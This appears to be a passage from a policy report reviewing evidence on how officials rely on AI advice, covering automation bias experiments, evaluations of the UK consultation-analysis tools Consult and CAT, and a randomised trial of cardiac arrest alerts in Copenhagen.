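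Deference in the Dutch studies was low as well as equal, but this isn't clearly reassuring, because nothing in the task establishes that the score was wrong. If it really was 95% accurate, the participants who trusted a few lines from a personnel officer may have dismissed the wrong teacher, and the results would then show widespread rejection of good advice. The experiment measures how people weigh a number against a written description when both appear in the same table. An official who has to open a long file to find the contradiction might never see it.

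### The civil servants and the Moroccan name

The second and third studies also tested selective adherence. The teacher with the lowest score had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch citizens of Moroccan background, for half of the participants and a typical Dutch surname for the other half. If stereotypes affect how people use advice, participants should follow the low score more often when it belongs to El Amrani. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc limited this analysis to the 792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent.

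| Share who followed the low score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both sources, 12.3% of citizens followed the score against El Amrani and 8.6% followed it against the teacher with the Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc count this as selective adherence, but the evidence is weak. The difference is significant on their planned one-sided test (p = 0.04) but not on the stricter two-sided test (p = 0.08). Nearly all of it comes from people who thought consultants had produced the score. The study therefore provides little direct evidence that people apply stereotypes when using an algorithm's advice, though the sample was too small to show that the algorithm label reduced the bias.

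The civil servants showed the reverse pattern. They followed the low score less often for El Amrani (5.0%) than for the teacher with the Dutch name (8.3%), regardless of the score's source. The civil servants answered the survey a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. A third of the participants named the scandal as an example of how public bodies use algorithms.

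Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. One comparison supports the claim about wariness. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that is no longer significant. The result on names has other possible explanations. The invitation came from a panel linked to the government, so officials may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. They may also be less prejudiced than the general public, though Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt this because other research has found discrimination among officials.

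Nobody ran the experiment on these civil servants before the scandal, so the data cannot establish whether Dutch officials are immune to selective adherence. They may have behaved much like the citizens a year earlier, and may do so again once the scandal has faded.

### A task with a right answer

The experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* uses a task that has a right answer. It compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. After answering, they usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The main analysis uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice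 against a picture guide.

The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public in 9.0%. These figures are lower than the rate at which people followed wrong advice, because they appear to cover every easy round with AI advice, and about half of that advice was correct. Using only the rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

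The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion seems too strong. If half of the cadets' 516 rounds had correct advice, the researchers counted rejections in 229 of roughly 258 such rounds. A rate that high is plausible only if the count includes people whose first answer was already right and so had no reason to switch. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

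The researchers attribute the cadets' better performance to military education and experience with AI, but the cadets were also much better at telling the aircraft apart. They got 77% right in practice rounds, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who can tell the aircraft apart need less advice. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI. However, the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had used a chatbot. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that training works.

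The cadets did respond to information about quality. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way. Members of the public changed theirs about as often in both cases. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference in either group, as among the Dutch citizens.

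### Advice that fits what people already think

In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Such officers can correct the system when their intuition is better than its prediction, but they will also confirm errors they would have made themselves and reject correct recommendations that contradict their intuition. A system trained on past police decisions may well make some of the same mistakes as the officers.

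*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's research centre on how people use an AI system they know may discriminate. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants were not public officials, but they made a similar kind of choice, picking one of two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. Some worked alone, while others had either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate.

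The participants were just as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. They tended to favour women when they had no AI advice. This preference disappeared with the fair system, and they favoured men with the generic one. The fair system did not remove bias based on nationality.

Yet the participants did not follow either system very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were paid according to how well a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this reluctance to follow the advice as algorithm aversion, but the participants' choices still reflected some of the discrimination in the advice.

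Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, surveyed 1,019 people with experience in policing or law. Respondents expressed misgivings about AI but used its advice anyway. When predicting whether someone would reoffend, they gave an algorithm's advice more weight than advice from their peers or an experienced judge. When deciding on warrants after a facial recognition match, they relied on the match more than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. For sentencing, they gave an algorithm's advice about as much weight as a judge's, and preferred the advice of prosecutors and experienced probation officers.

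These results seem to conflict with those from the Dutch civil servants, who trusted consultants over the algorithm. The scandal may explain part of the difference. So may the choice of human adviser, since officials have less reason to trust an anonymous informant than a consultant with a reported accuracy of 95%. Officials do not seem to have a fixed attitude to algorithms that an agency could plan around.

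### Emergency officials

Officials also make systematic errors without AI. In a national survey of US county emergency managers, one group chose between a flood plan that would certainly lose 75 of 100 houses and a plan with a 75% chance of losing all of them and a 25% chance of losing none. In this group, 89% took the gamble. Another group faced the same choice described in terms of houses saved, and only 42% gambled. In a second scenario, 68% said they would probably activate a costly emergency plan when the chance of flooding was given as "1 out of 10", compared with 43% when it was given as a "0.1 probability".

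Fewer than one in five of the managers who received the survey responded, but the differences are large. They are a reminder that officials who decide without AI advice have biases of their own. Even a perfectly accurate AI forecast could lead to different decisions depending on whether it is written as "0.1" or "1 out of 10".

Zhong and Xu, writing in *Risk Analysis*, also found that presentation mattered in an experiment with 322 Chinese emergency officials. They varied whether an AI's reasoning resembled the officials' own and whether its recommendations expressed empathy, and each official saw one of the four combinations. Familiar reasoning made officials considerably more willing to adopt the advice, while empathy had a weaker, separate effect. Zhong and Xu suggest that familiar reasoning gives officials a justification they can defend if something goes wrong. However, neither feature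 makes the advice more accurate, and officials could find a wrong recommendation especially hard to reject when its rationale is familiar.

*Decision-Making in Disaster Relief Operations* (Simões-Marques, Teodoro and Nunes, 2022) describes a tabletop exercise that comes closer to actual disaster management. Twelve Portuguese Navy officers with disaster relief training or experience were asked to assign ten response units to twenty incidents. The four scenarios became more complex, first adding the skills each incident required, then its priority, then which units were available. The officers worked alone first, and after two minutes they had to switch to a pen of another colour, which put them under mild time pressure. They could then accept or reject a plan from a decision-support system, which came with an explanation.

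Without the system's advice, most officers produced plans that were slower or otherwise less efficient than the system's, and in the two hardest scenarios three-quarters of them relied wholly or mostly on intuition. After receiving the advice, officers in every scenario most often agreed completely that the plan was satisfactory and that the decision was easy.

The exercise shows that experienced officers may welcome such a system, but it doesn't show whether they would catch its mistakes, because the researchers never gave them a deliberately bad plan. The comparison of costs also favours the system, since the researchers judged the officers' plans by the criteria the system was designed to optimise. An officer who knew that a road was likely to flood would get no credit for avoiding it if the table of travel times didn't account for flooding.

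### Training, explanations and other remedies

Several laws require agencies to train reviewers, but these experiments provide little evidence on whether training works. The West Point results are encouraging, but cadets differ from other young people in many ways besides their courses. A proper test would train a randomly chosen group of officials, then show trained and untrained officials the same planted errors.

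Explanations of AI advice have done little to help officials use it well. Selten and colleagues found that explanations had no effect on police officers' trust in the recommendations. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compares text, visual and combined explanations of a predictive policing system among retired police officers and lay people. The combined version increased the officers' stated trust in the system but did not improve their decisions. None of the versions helped participants match their trust to how trustworthy the system was.

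Explanations can help if they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises a series of five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A benefits officer can quickly verify a message that a claimant's income is over the limit if it links to the payslip, but a chart of how much each of a thousand variables contributed to a risk score gives her nothing to look up. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which people relied less on an LLM's wrong answers, and became more confident in their own answers, when the LLM's responses listed sources.

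Another remedy, which researchers call "cognitive forcing", is to make people decide before they see the advice. According to *AI Watchdog*, this reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But in a 373-participant experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three versions of cognitive forcing all failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In the West Point experiment, all participants answered before they saw any advice, and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

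Deciding first also takes more time, because the official has to work through the whole case herself. This might be acceptable for a decision to remove a child from home, or for a random sample of routine cases. It makes less sense for a tool that summarises 10,000 consultation replies, since a civil servant who had read them all would have little need for the summary. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes an alternative in which the system sets out the evidence for and against each possible outcome without recommending one. The official must reach her own conclusion, but she still depends on the system to find the evidence.

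An agency can also make reviewers justify their choices in writing. If officials have to explain only their overrides, agreeing with the system becomes the easier option. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) tested a requirement to explain acceptances as well as rejections, though with students judging AI suggestions for improving their writing. All 129 students in the main comparison had to accept or reject eight suggestions one at a time, and about half also had to give a short reason for each decision. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of writing a reason from the effect of considering each suggestion individually. Agencies could run the same comparison with caseworkers, using AI advice that contains planted errors.

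If Zhong and Xu are right that officials look for advice they can defend, even a balanced rule requiring reasons may push them towards the recommendation with the most presentable rationale. Whoever reads the reasons would need to check some of them against the file.

In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They also said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. Such a reviewer may recognise a discriminatory recommendation and approve it anyway because she thinks her employer wants it, and a better-designed screen would then make little difference.

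### What invented cases leave out

Participants spend a few minutes on an invented case and then return to their normal work. The Dutch participants made one decision each, and the cadets typically finished their whole survey in 12 minutes. A seven-second limit creates some pressure, but not the same pressure as having forty files left at the end of a shift.

Participants in experiments also have no time to form habits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that the classic evidence of automation bias comes from aviation and healthcare, where people use reliable automation every day. Experiments also include far more wrong advice than a good system would give. In the West Point study, about half the advice was wrong. An official who handles 20 cases a day with a system that errs in 2% of them would encounter one error every two or three days, and rare errors are easier to miss.

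Career risk is largely missing from these experiments as well. In the survey of American emergency managers, 27% of those who imagined failing to prepare for a flood that then happened said they would be extremely worried about their jobs. Only 3% of those who imagined preparing for a flood that never came said the same. An AI warning on file could strengthen that fear, because an official who ignored it would have to explain why. She might then follow warnings she thought were wrong. Gaudeul and colleagues paid people according to their choices, but the average payment was about six euros or less, and nobody risked a reprimand.

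A bad decision about a fictional teacher also harms no one. Real consequences could make officials more careful, or more inclined to use the system to avoid blame. They might also make officials less tempted to give the answer that looks best to a researcher, which matters especially in studies of prejudice.

Finally, in most of these tasks, people choose from a short list. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier research on over-reliance mainly used multiple-choice questions with right and wrong answers. Officials who use LLMs often have to edit a draft or approve a summary without an alternative to compare it with.

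## Tests of AI tools that analyse public consultation responses

Civil servants who use an LLM to analyse a public consultation do this kind of editing and approving. They must accurately report what thousands of people wrote in answer to open questions. Two British tools for this task have detailed public evaluations. The Incubator for AI, a team inside the UK government, built Consult. The Department for Transport built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI research.

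The UK government reports that Consult has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments and plans to offer the tool to all central departments from 2027. The team is still testing it on a small number of consultations and has a waiting list, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. CAT had processed about 200,000 responses by the time the Department for Transport published its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* in 2025.

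### From responses to themes

Both tools generate a list of themes for each question. Officials revise and approve the list, and the tools then match each response to the themes it mentions.

According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Consult generates themes by passing supporters' and opponents' responses to an LLM in separate batches, then merging the resulting lists and rewording any topic that takes a side. CAT goes through the responses several times, each in a different random order, as if several analysts were working separately, and then merges the results. It also lists what the Department for Transport calls "golden insights", points that may matter for policy even if only a few people raised them.

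Officials have the most influence when they sign off the themes. In a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, policy staff read Consult's list of themes, along with the longer list from before the final merge and some example responses. They asked an engineer to merge, split or add themes, and repeated this until everyone agreed. CAT's reviewers read a random sample of responses alongside the themes and give a written reason for each theme they approve. A calculator gives a suggested sample size, which is 120 for a question with 5,000 responses and 15 themes that each appear in at least 5% of responses. Reviewers should read more if new themes keep turning up.

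In the mapping step, an LLM assigns each response the approved themes that apply to it. CAT repeats this with several LLMs and keeps a theme for a response only if most of them assign it. A theme missing from the approved list cannot be assigned to any response, however many people raised it.

### The F1 score

Both teams measure mapping with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when themes are missed or wrongly added. A consultation on advertising unhealthy food, for example, might have three themes: freedom of choice, food labelling and the price of healthy food.

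For the first response, the tool ticks choice and labelling. A reviewer agrees with both and adds price. Everything the tool ticked was right by the reviewer's standard, so its precision is 1. It found two of the reviewer's three themes, so its recall is 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 2/3 ÷ 5/3 = 0.8

For the second response, the tool and the reviewer both tick labelling and price, which gives an F1 of 1. The average F1 is 0.9, although the tool matched the reviewer exactly on only one of the two responses. The average is higher than the share of exact matches here because partial matches also count towards F1.

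F1 measures agreement between the reviewer's ticks and the tool's. Treating the reviewer's ticks as the prediction and the tool's as the standard swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged. F1 can therefore compare two people as easily as a person and a tool, but it doesn't show which of them is right. There is no accepted threshold for a good score, and the natural benchmark is how well people agree with one another.

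The scores from the mapping step also do not reflect errors in the list of themes. The Department for Transport cites a 2024 experiment, by a team that included some of CAT's developers, in which LLMs generated themes and then mapped responses to them. The best F1 score was 0.45, measured against a human analysis that used themes generated by people.

### What the Consult evaluations found

In an early test of Consult, two policy advisers and the AI each assigned themes to 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser supplied what she considered the correct answers. Counting only exact matches, the AI agreed with her 62% of the time and the advisers agreed with her 70% to 73% of the time. The people took six hours, compared with three minutes for the AI, and made procedural slips, such as skipping a response, in almost 2.5% of cases. The Department for Science, Innovation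 and Technology does not specify whether the senior adviser had seen the AI's answers. If she had not, this was probably the fairest test so far of how well Consult assigns themes to responses.

The Incubator has since used a different design to test Consult on live consultations. Reviewers see each response with the tool's themes already ticked, change any ticks they disagree with, and save the result.

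| | Scottish cosmetic procedures | Independent Water Commission | Pathways to Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses the reviewer left unchanged | 60% | 64–69% | 73% |
| F1 between Consult and reviewers | 0.76 | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.816 |
| Identical themes from two reviewers | not measured | 55% | 65% |
| F1 between two reviewers | not measured | 0.74 | 0.710 |

In the Scottish test, six officials divided up the responses in about 2,000 submissions and took a median of 23 seconds to review each response. The Incubator for AI concluded that their changes had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes, which it considers more important for policy than exact counts. But on one question, Consult ranked theme A first with 318 responses and theme B second with 277. After the reviewers' changes, B was first with 329 and A second with 250. No theme on that question moved more than one place, but a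 minister who asked for the most common concern would have got a different answer. On two other questions, one theme moved five places.

Most of the removals on that question involved theme A, and nearly a third of the additions involved theme B. If errors cluster like this, officials who check a small sample could find the error-prone themes early and rewrite their descriptions.

The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, had two groups of experts check Consult's work. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the tool agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours the tool because it could match either group. A fairer figure, from the Incubator for AI's *Insights*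 page, is that reviewers left 64% to 69% of responses unchanged.

The largest test used Pathways to Work, a consultation by the Department for Work and Pensions on disability benefits and employment support. The Incubator for AI had 125 people review Consult's mapping of 87,738 responses, with a median time of 19 seconds per response. They left the mapping unchanged for 73% of responses. Agreement, measured by F1 score, was 0.816 between Consult and a single reviewer and 0.710 between two reviewers. The Incubator concludes that Consult's mapping is at least as good as a human process.

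### Two reviewers with the same starting point

That conclusion doesn't follow, because both reviewers began from Consult's answer. When two people each make a few changes to the same draft, their versions will usually be closer to the draft than to each other.

By the Incubator's comparison, even a useless tool could agree with people better than people agree with one another. If a tool ticked themes at random and two hurried reviewers each changed its ticks on a randomly chosen 10% of responses, each reviewer would match the tool on 90% of responses. The reviewers would match each other on only about 81%, because they agree only when both leave a response alone (0.9 × 0.9) or happen to make the same change.

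The Water Commission figures suggest that something like this happened, with a much better tool. If 64% and 69% are the shares of responses that the two groups left unchanged, and 83% is the share that at least one group left unchanged, then both groups left about 50% unchanged (64 + 69 − 83). The groups gave identical answers for 55% of responses, so they made the same correction in only about 5%, even though at least one group changed something in about half. These figures could mean that most of the changes were matters of taste, or that each group missed errors that the other caught.

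The two Pathways scores also come from different phases. In the first phase, which produced the 0.710 score, two reviewers independently checked 1,000 responses to each of 17 questions. Policy experts then gave more feedback on the themes. In the second phase, which produced the 0.816 score, single reviewers checked up to 5,000 responses per question. Clearer themes or more practised reviewers could have raised the second score.

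F1 scores can differ greatly between phases. The Incubator separately tested responses that had come through a campaign on another website. In the first phase, Consult's F1 against the two reviewers was about 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the 0.48 between the reviewers themselves. In the second phase, it was about 0.86. Comparing across phases, as in the main result, would put the tool at 0.86 and people at 0.48, even though the tool scored slightly lower than people when both were measured in the same phase. The campaign results also show that reviewers who start from the tool's answer don't always stay close to it.

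In the second phase, the reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, and they spent longer on long responses, so they were clearly not approving everything. But nobody knows what share of Consult's errors they caught, which is *d* in the formula for errors after review. The Incubator could estimate *d* by deliberately changing the ticks on a small share of responses and counting how many of those changes the reviewers corrected. A second group that labelled the same responses from an empty form would provide the missing human benchmark.

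### CAT's blind and live tests

In a blind evaluation, the Department for Transport compared CAT's output with the work of people who had analysed the same responses without seeing that output. In the department's live pilots, officials instead started from CAT's output and corrected it, much as Consult's reviewers did.

| | Blind test | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Share of human themes that CAT found (recall) | 75% | 90% |
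| Share of CAT's themes that matched human ones (precision) | 50% | 91% |
| Mapping F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Mapping recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Mapping precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |

CAT did better on every measure when people had seen its answer first. The department warns of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an initial answer. Anchoring is related to the automation bias that researchers test for in experiments, but it does not require any special trust in machines.

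Precision changed the most between the blind test and the live pilots. In the blind test, half of CAT's themes had no counterpart in the human lists. The department suggests that some of these were real themes that the human analysts had missed or thought too minor, and that others may have been invented. In the live pilots, officials kept 91% of CAT's themes largely unchanged. The same thing happened in mapping, where unnecessary ticks were easy to leave in place once they were on the screen. People working alone did not assign 29% of the themes that CAT had ticked, but reviewers who saw the ticks removed only 4%.

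"Recall" also means something different in the two tests. In the live pilots, it fell only when a reviewer added a new theme. CAT's perfect recall on a consultation about booking driving tests therefore means that officials added no themes to its lists for any of the six questions. They may have been right, since the sample they read might have contained no others.

Anchoring can't explain the whole gap, because the tests used different material. The blind test covered 11 questions, while the live pilots covered 32 questions for themes and seven for mapping. Some of the live pilots also used newer models. Paid crowd-workers wrote the answers to eight of the blind-test questions and did most of the labelling for them. The other three questions came from a real call for ideas on transport strategy, and researchers at the department labelled the responses. On those three, CAT's mapping F1 averaged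 0.82, closer to the 0.93 from the pilots.

The transport strategy questions also allow a closer comparison for themes. CAT found an average of 75% of the human themes in the three blind questions and 84% in the 19 live questions from the same exercise, a gap of nine points rather than 15. Even so, the blind test used an LLM to judge whether differently worded themes were the same, and it sometimes got this wrong.

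The evaluation's best evidence for anchoring comes from two researchers labelling responses without AI. They separately labelled 50 responses to one transport strategy question, and their agreement was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected by chance (1 is perfect). For two other questions, each researcher labelled all the responses to one and checked a tenth of the other's work, and agreement was 0.99. These questions may have been easier, but people seem to disagree far less when they check someone else's labels than when they produce their own.

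On the question that the researchers labelled separately, CAT's agreement with them was 0.60, well below their agreement with each other. The crowd-workers agreed with one another much less than the researchers did, and on all eight of their questions CAT's agreement with them was 0.02 to 0.05 higher than their agreement with each other. Whether CAT is as good as a human therefore depends on which humans it is compared with. A sample of 50 responses to one question is too small to show whether it is as good as trained researchers.

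All these results also come from older models. The tested version of CAT used Google's Gemini models from 2025 or earlier, and the record of Consult lists GPT-4o. Current models are much more capable and would probably make fewer mistakes. But the department had to rewrite and retest its instructions each time it changed models, so an old score doesn't automatically apply to a new version. Better models also wouldn't stop reviewers from anchoring on the output.

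### What reviewers should spend their time on

The Department for Transport advises officials to focus on reviewing the themes and interpreting the results, which includes reading responses to choose quotations. It makes checking the mapping of responses to themes optional.

There is a good case for this order of priorities, because a missing theme affects everyone who raised it, while a wrong tick affects only one response. Exact percentages also mean little in a consultation, because respondents choose to take part and do not represent the public. The department's guidance recommends phrases like "a dominant view was" over "47% of respondents felt".

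Reviewing themes is hard work, however. CAT's users reported spending an average of 160 minutes per 100 responses. The Scottish officials found the sign-off demanding and said it got no easier with practice. They could not edit the themes afterwards, so they also worried that the themes had to be perfect.

The officials' changes to the theme list did not always help. During mapping, reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times for points outside the approved list, while Consult used it only 47 times. Some of these labels were mistakes or a way to record general opposition. But officials later found that Consult's original long list had covered most of the missing themes, which either the software's final merge or their own edits had removed. They concluded that they should have trusted the original list more. They were judging their own work in hindsight, but their review plausibly added errors.

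The advice to make mapping checks optional is harder to accept. CAT's users found responses where the tool had misread the writer's attitude or, as they put it, "read too much between the lines". If this happens often with one theme, that theme's count will be wrong, and only someone who checks the mapping will find out.

CAT gives each count a confidence interval, but the interval doesn't account for labelling errors. The software calculates it by repeatedly drawing random samples from the labelled responses and measuring how much the count varies, which treats every label as correct. The driving-test consultation had an average of 25,600 responses per question. If CAT assigned a theme to 25% of them, the interval would run from about 24.5% to 25.5%. In the blind test, an average of 71% of CAT's labels were right, and it found an average of 90% of the responses that mentioned a theme. At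 those rates, the true share would be about 20%, far outside the interval.

The developers also tried to use the model's confidence to flag labels that might be wrong. Its confidence was near the maximum for every label they tested, including those that human reviewers thought were wrong.

A small check of the mapping seems worth requiring. An official could label 100 responses per question from scratch and compare the counts with CAT's. This would take much less work than checking every response, and the official wouldn't be anchored by CAT's labels. Some of the Scottish officials also wanted to stop checking every response, but were uneasy about relying on outputs that no human had checked.

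Public support may also depend on human checks. Nesta, a British innovation charity, held discussions about Consult with 144 members of the public. Most were comfortable with it because it handled a small part of the process, made no decisions and had human oversight. A department that dropped checks to save money would remove one of the reasons people gave for accepting the tool.

Officials may still have to read the responses when they use an AI tool. According to the Incubator for AI, Consult's software helped officials find the main themes faster in 800 responses about digital inclusion, but they still had to read every response to write the report.

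### Checks for bias

An LLM might misread people who write in a second language or use unfamiliar slang, and their views would count for less. Both teams checked the mapping for such differences.

In Pathways to Work, Consult's F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who did not. Reviewers chose "None of the above" equally often for both groups (4.4%), which suggests that the list of themes covered their responses about equally well. The figure was 5.8% for people who preferred not to answer the disability question.

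This is reassuring, but anchoring makes it weaker evidence. If Consult missed more of what disabled people wrote and reviewers overlooked those omissions, F1 would still be similar for both groups. The Department for Transport's check avoids this problem because people had labelled the responses without seeing CAT's output. It covered about 1,200 people and three questions, and compared accuracy by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language. Accuracy was less than three percentage points higher for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents than for white respondents. The department found no meaningful differences for the other characteristics.

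The respondents were paid participants from an online research platform, so they were probably more comfortable with written English and computers than many people who respond to consultations. Only 11 were 70 or older and only seven had no formal qualifications, so these groups were too small to analyse. The check also excluded theme generation. If CAT left a concern of older bus passengers off its list of themes, its mapping could still be equally accurate for every age group.

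### Organised campaigns

Campaign groups often ask their supporters to respond to consultations, and sometimes supply the text of the response. The Independent Water Commission (2025) reported that 48,345 of its 50,114 responses (about 96%) came through four campaigns.

Consult reportedly analysed more than 50,000 responses, but the commission did not handle them all in the same way. It merged campaign answers into the main analysis when the campaign had asked the same question as the consultation, and noted where this had greatly increased the number of responses. It dealt separately with a campaign that used a single template and with another whose survey had different questions. Policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities.

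These choices can affect the result more than the accuracy of the mapping does. One question about respondents' backgrounds received 1,650 direct answers and 24,340 from one campaign, almost 15 times as many. If an open question had the same ratio and an official merged the answers, the most common theme would almost certainly be the campaign's, even if the software made no mistakes. Accuracy scores can be misleading for a similar reason. If 900 people send the same letter, the software's reading of it counts 900 times in the score, whether it is right or wrong.

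### Rare views and the duty to consider responses

Counting themes favours points that many people make. When the Incubator compared rankings in Pathways to Work, it left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses. In the second phase, reviewers marked 4.5% of responses as "None of the above". The Incubator reasonably takes this as evidence that the list had missed no common theme, but this still amounts to about 3,200 answers with a substantive point that no listed theme covered.

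CAT's golden insights are meant to preserve such points. The department reports that CAT found 90% of the golden insights on the final lists in the live pilots, but reviewers could add an insight CAT had missed only if they came across it. If 25 of 5,000 respondents make the same point, a random sample of 120 responses has about a 55% chance of missing it. The calculator's 95% confidence applies only to main themes.

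These omissions are legally more serious than a low score would suggest. In England, a public body that consults must conscientiously take the responses into account before it decides. The High Court adopted this rule in *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), a dispute over school closures, and the Supreme Court endorsed it in *R (Moseley) v Haringey* (2014). A minister may rely on a summary from her officials instead of reading every response. But in a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal rejected the idea that a minister automatically knows whatever her officials know. If a summary leaves out something she was legally required to consider, a court may find her decision unlawful.

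In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to consider the comments they receive on most proposed regulations. The Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency must also respond to significant comments. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Court suspended an air pollution rule because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to properly answer a concern in the comments about whether the rule would still make sense if some states dropped out.

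A comment can be significant even if only one person makes it. A tool could reach an F1 of 0.95 and still miss a comment from the one engineer who points out that a safety rule relies on the wrong measurement. It could also miscount two popular themes by hundreds of responses without giving anyone grounds for a legal complaint, as long as officials had understood and weighed both arguments.

Neither country's general rule specifies whether a person must read each response. In May 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged legal concerns about using AI while ensuring that officials appropriately read and consider all responses, and said it was working through those concerns with lawyers. Until courts give clearer guidance, the Water Commission's practice of having experts read the long submissions looks prudent, since detailed technical objections are most likely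 to appear there. This practice gives less protection to a member of the public who makes an equally good point in two sentences on the online form.

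## Randomised trials in ambulance dispatch and child protection

Tests of consultation tools measure how closely people agree with the software, but not whether it improves their decisions. Ambulance services and child protection agencies have tested this in randomised trials. A computer randomly chooses which real cases staff handle with the system's advice. Staff handle the other cases as usual, and researchers compare the results.

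Comparisons without random assignment can easily mislead. If an agency compares its results before and after it introduces a tool, new staff or a bad flu season may explain the difference. Comparing cases in which staff followed the advice with cases in which they overrode it can also mislead, because staff may override most often in confusing cases, which can end badly even when the override was right. If the groups are large enough, random assignment spreads the confusing cases roughly evenly across both, along with any differences that nobody recorded. To keep this advantage, researchers have to compare the whole groups, including the cases in which staff ignored the advice.

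These trials compare staff who have the system with staff who do not. The difference between the groups measures the net effect of the system's advice, which is the errors it prevents minus the errors it causes. No service in these trials let the computer decide alone, so any figure for what would have happened if staff had always followed the advice is a calculation, which is weaker evidence than the trial result.

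### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

A dispatcher who recognises that a patient's heart has stopped can talk the caller through CPR while the ambulance is on its way. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a machine-learning model that analysed live emergency calls in Copenhagen. Every second, it recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest. When the probability passed a threshold, a computer decided at random whether to show the dispatcher an alert. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, their instructions were to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately.

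Across 169,049 calls between September 2018 and December 2019, the model detected 85.0% of the 1,110 cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. But its alerts did not clearly help the dispatchers. They recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw an alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when the computer suppressed it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups.

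The dispatchers' rates are higher in the trial than across all calls because the trial included only arrests that the model had detected, which were probably easier for people to recognise too. Dispatchers who already recognise 90.5% of arrests can improve by at most 9.5 percentage points, but Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial around a gap of 10. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.6 to 6.8 points, so the alerts may have had no effect, or they may have helped dispatchers recognise more than half of the arrests they would otherwise have missed.

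Only 17.8% of the alerts were for real cardiac arrests. Cardiac arrests made up about 0.7% of the calls, and even a fairly accurate model will produce mostly false alarms when the event it detects is rare. The model raised an alert in 2.6% of the other calls, producing nearly 4,400 false alarms, compared with about 940 correct alerts. Dispatchers had good reason to distrust the alerts, since they were right 55.8% of the time when they suspected an arrest themselves.

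The main analysis left out these false alarms. Blomberg and colleagues excluded 4,588 of the 5,242 randomly assigned calls after randomisation, mostly because the Danish cardiac arrest register showed that no arrest had occurred. That makes sense for measuring how well dispatchers recognise real arrests. But the main result covers only the possible benefit of correct alerts, and does not show whether false ones led dispatchers to send emergency teams to people who did not need them.

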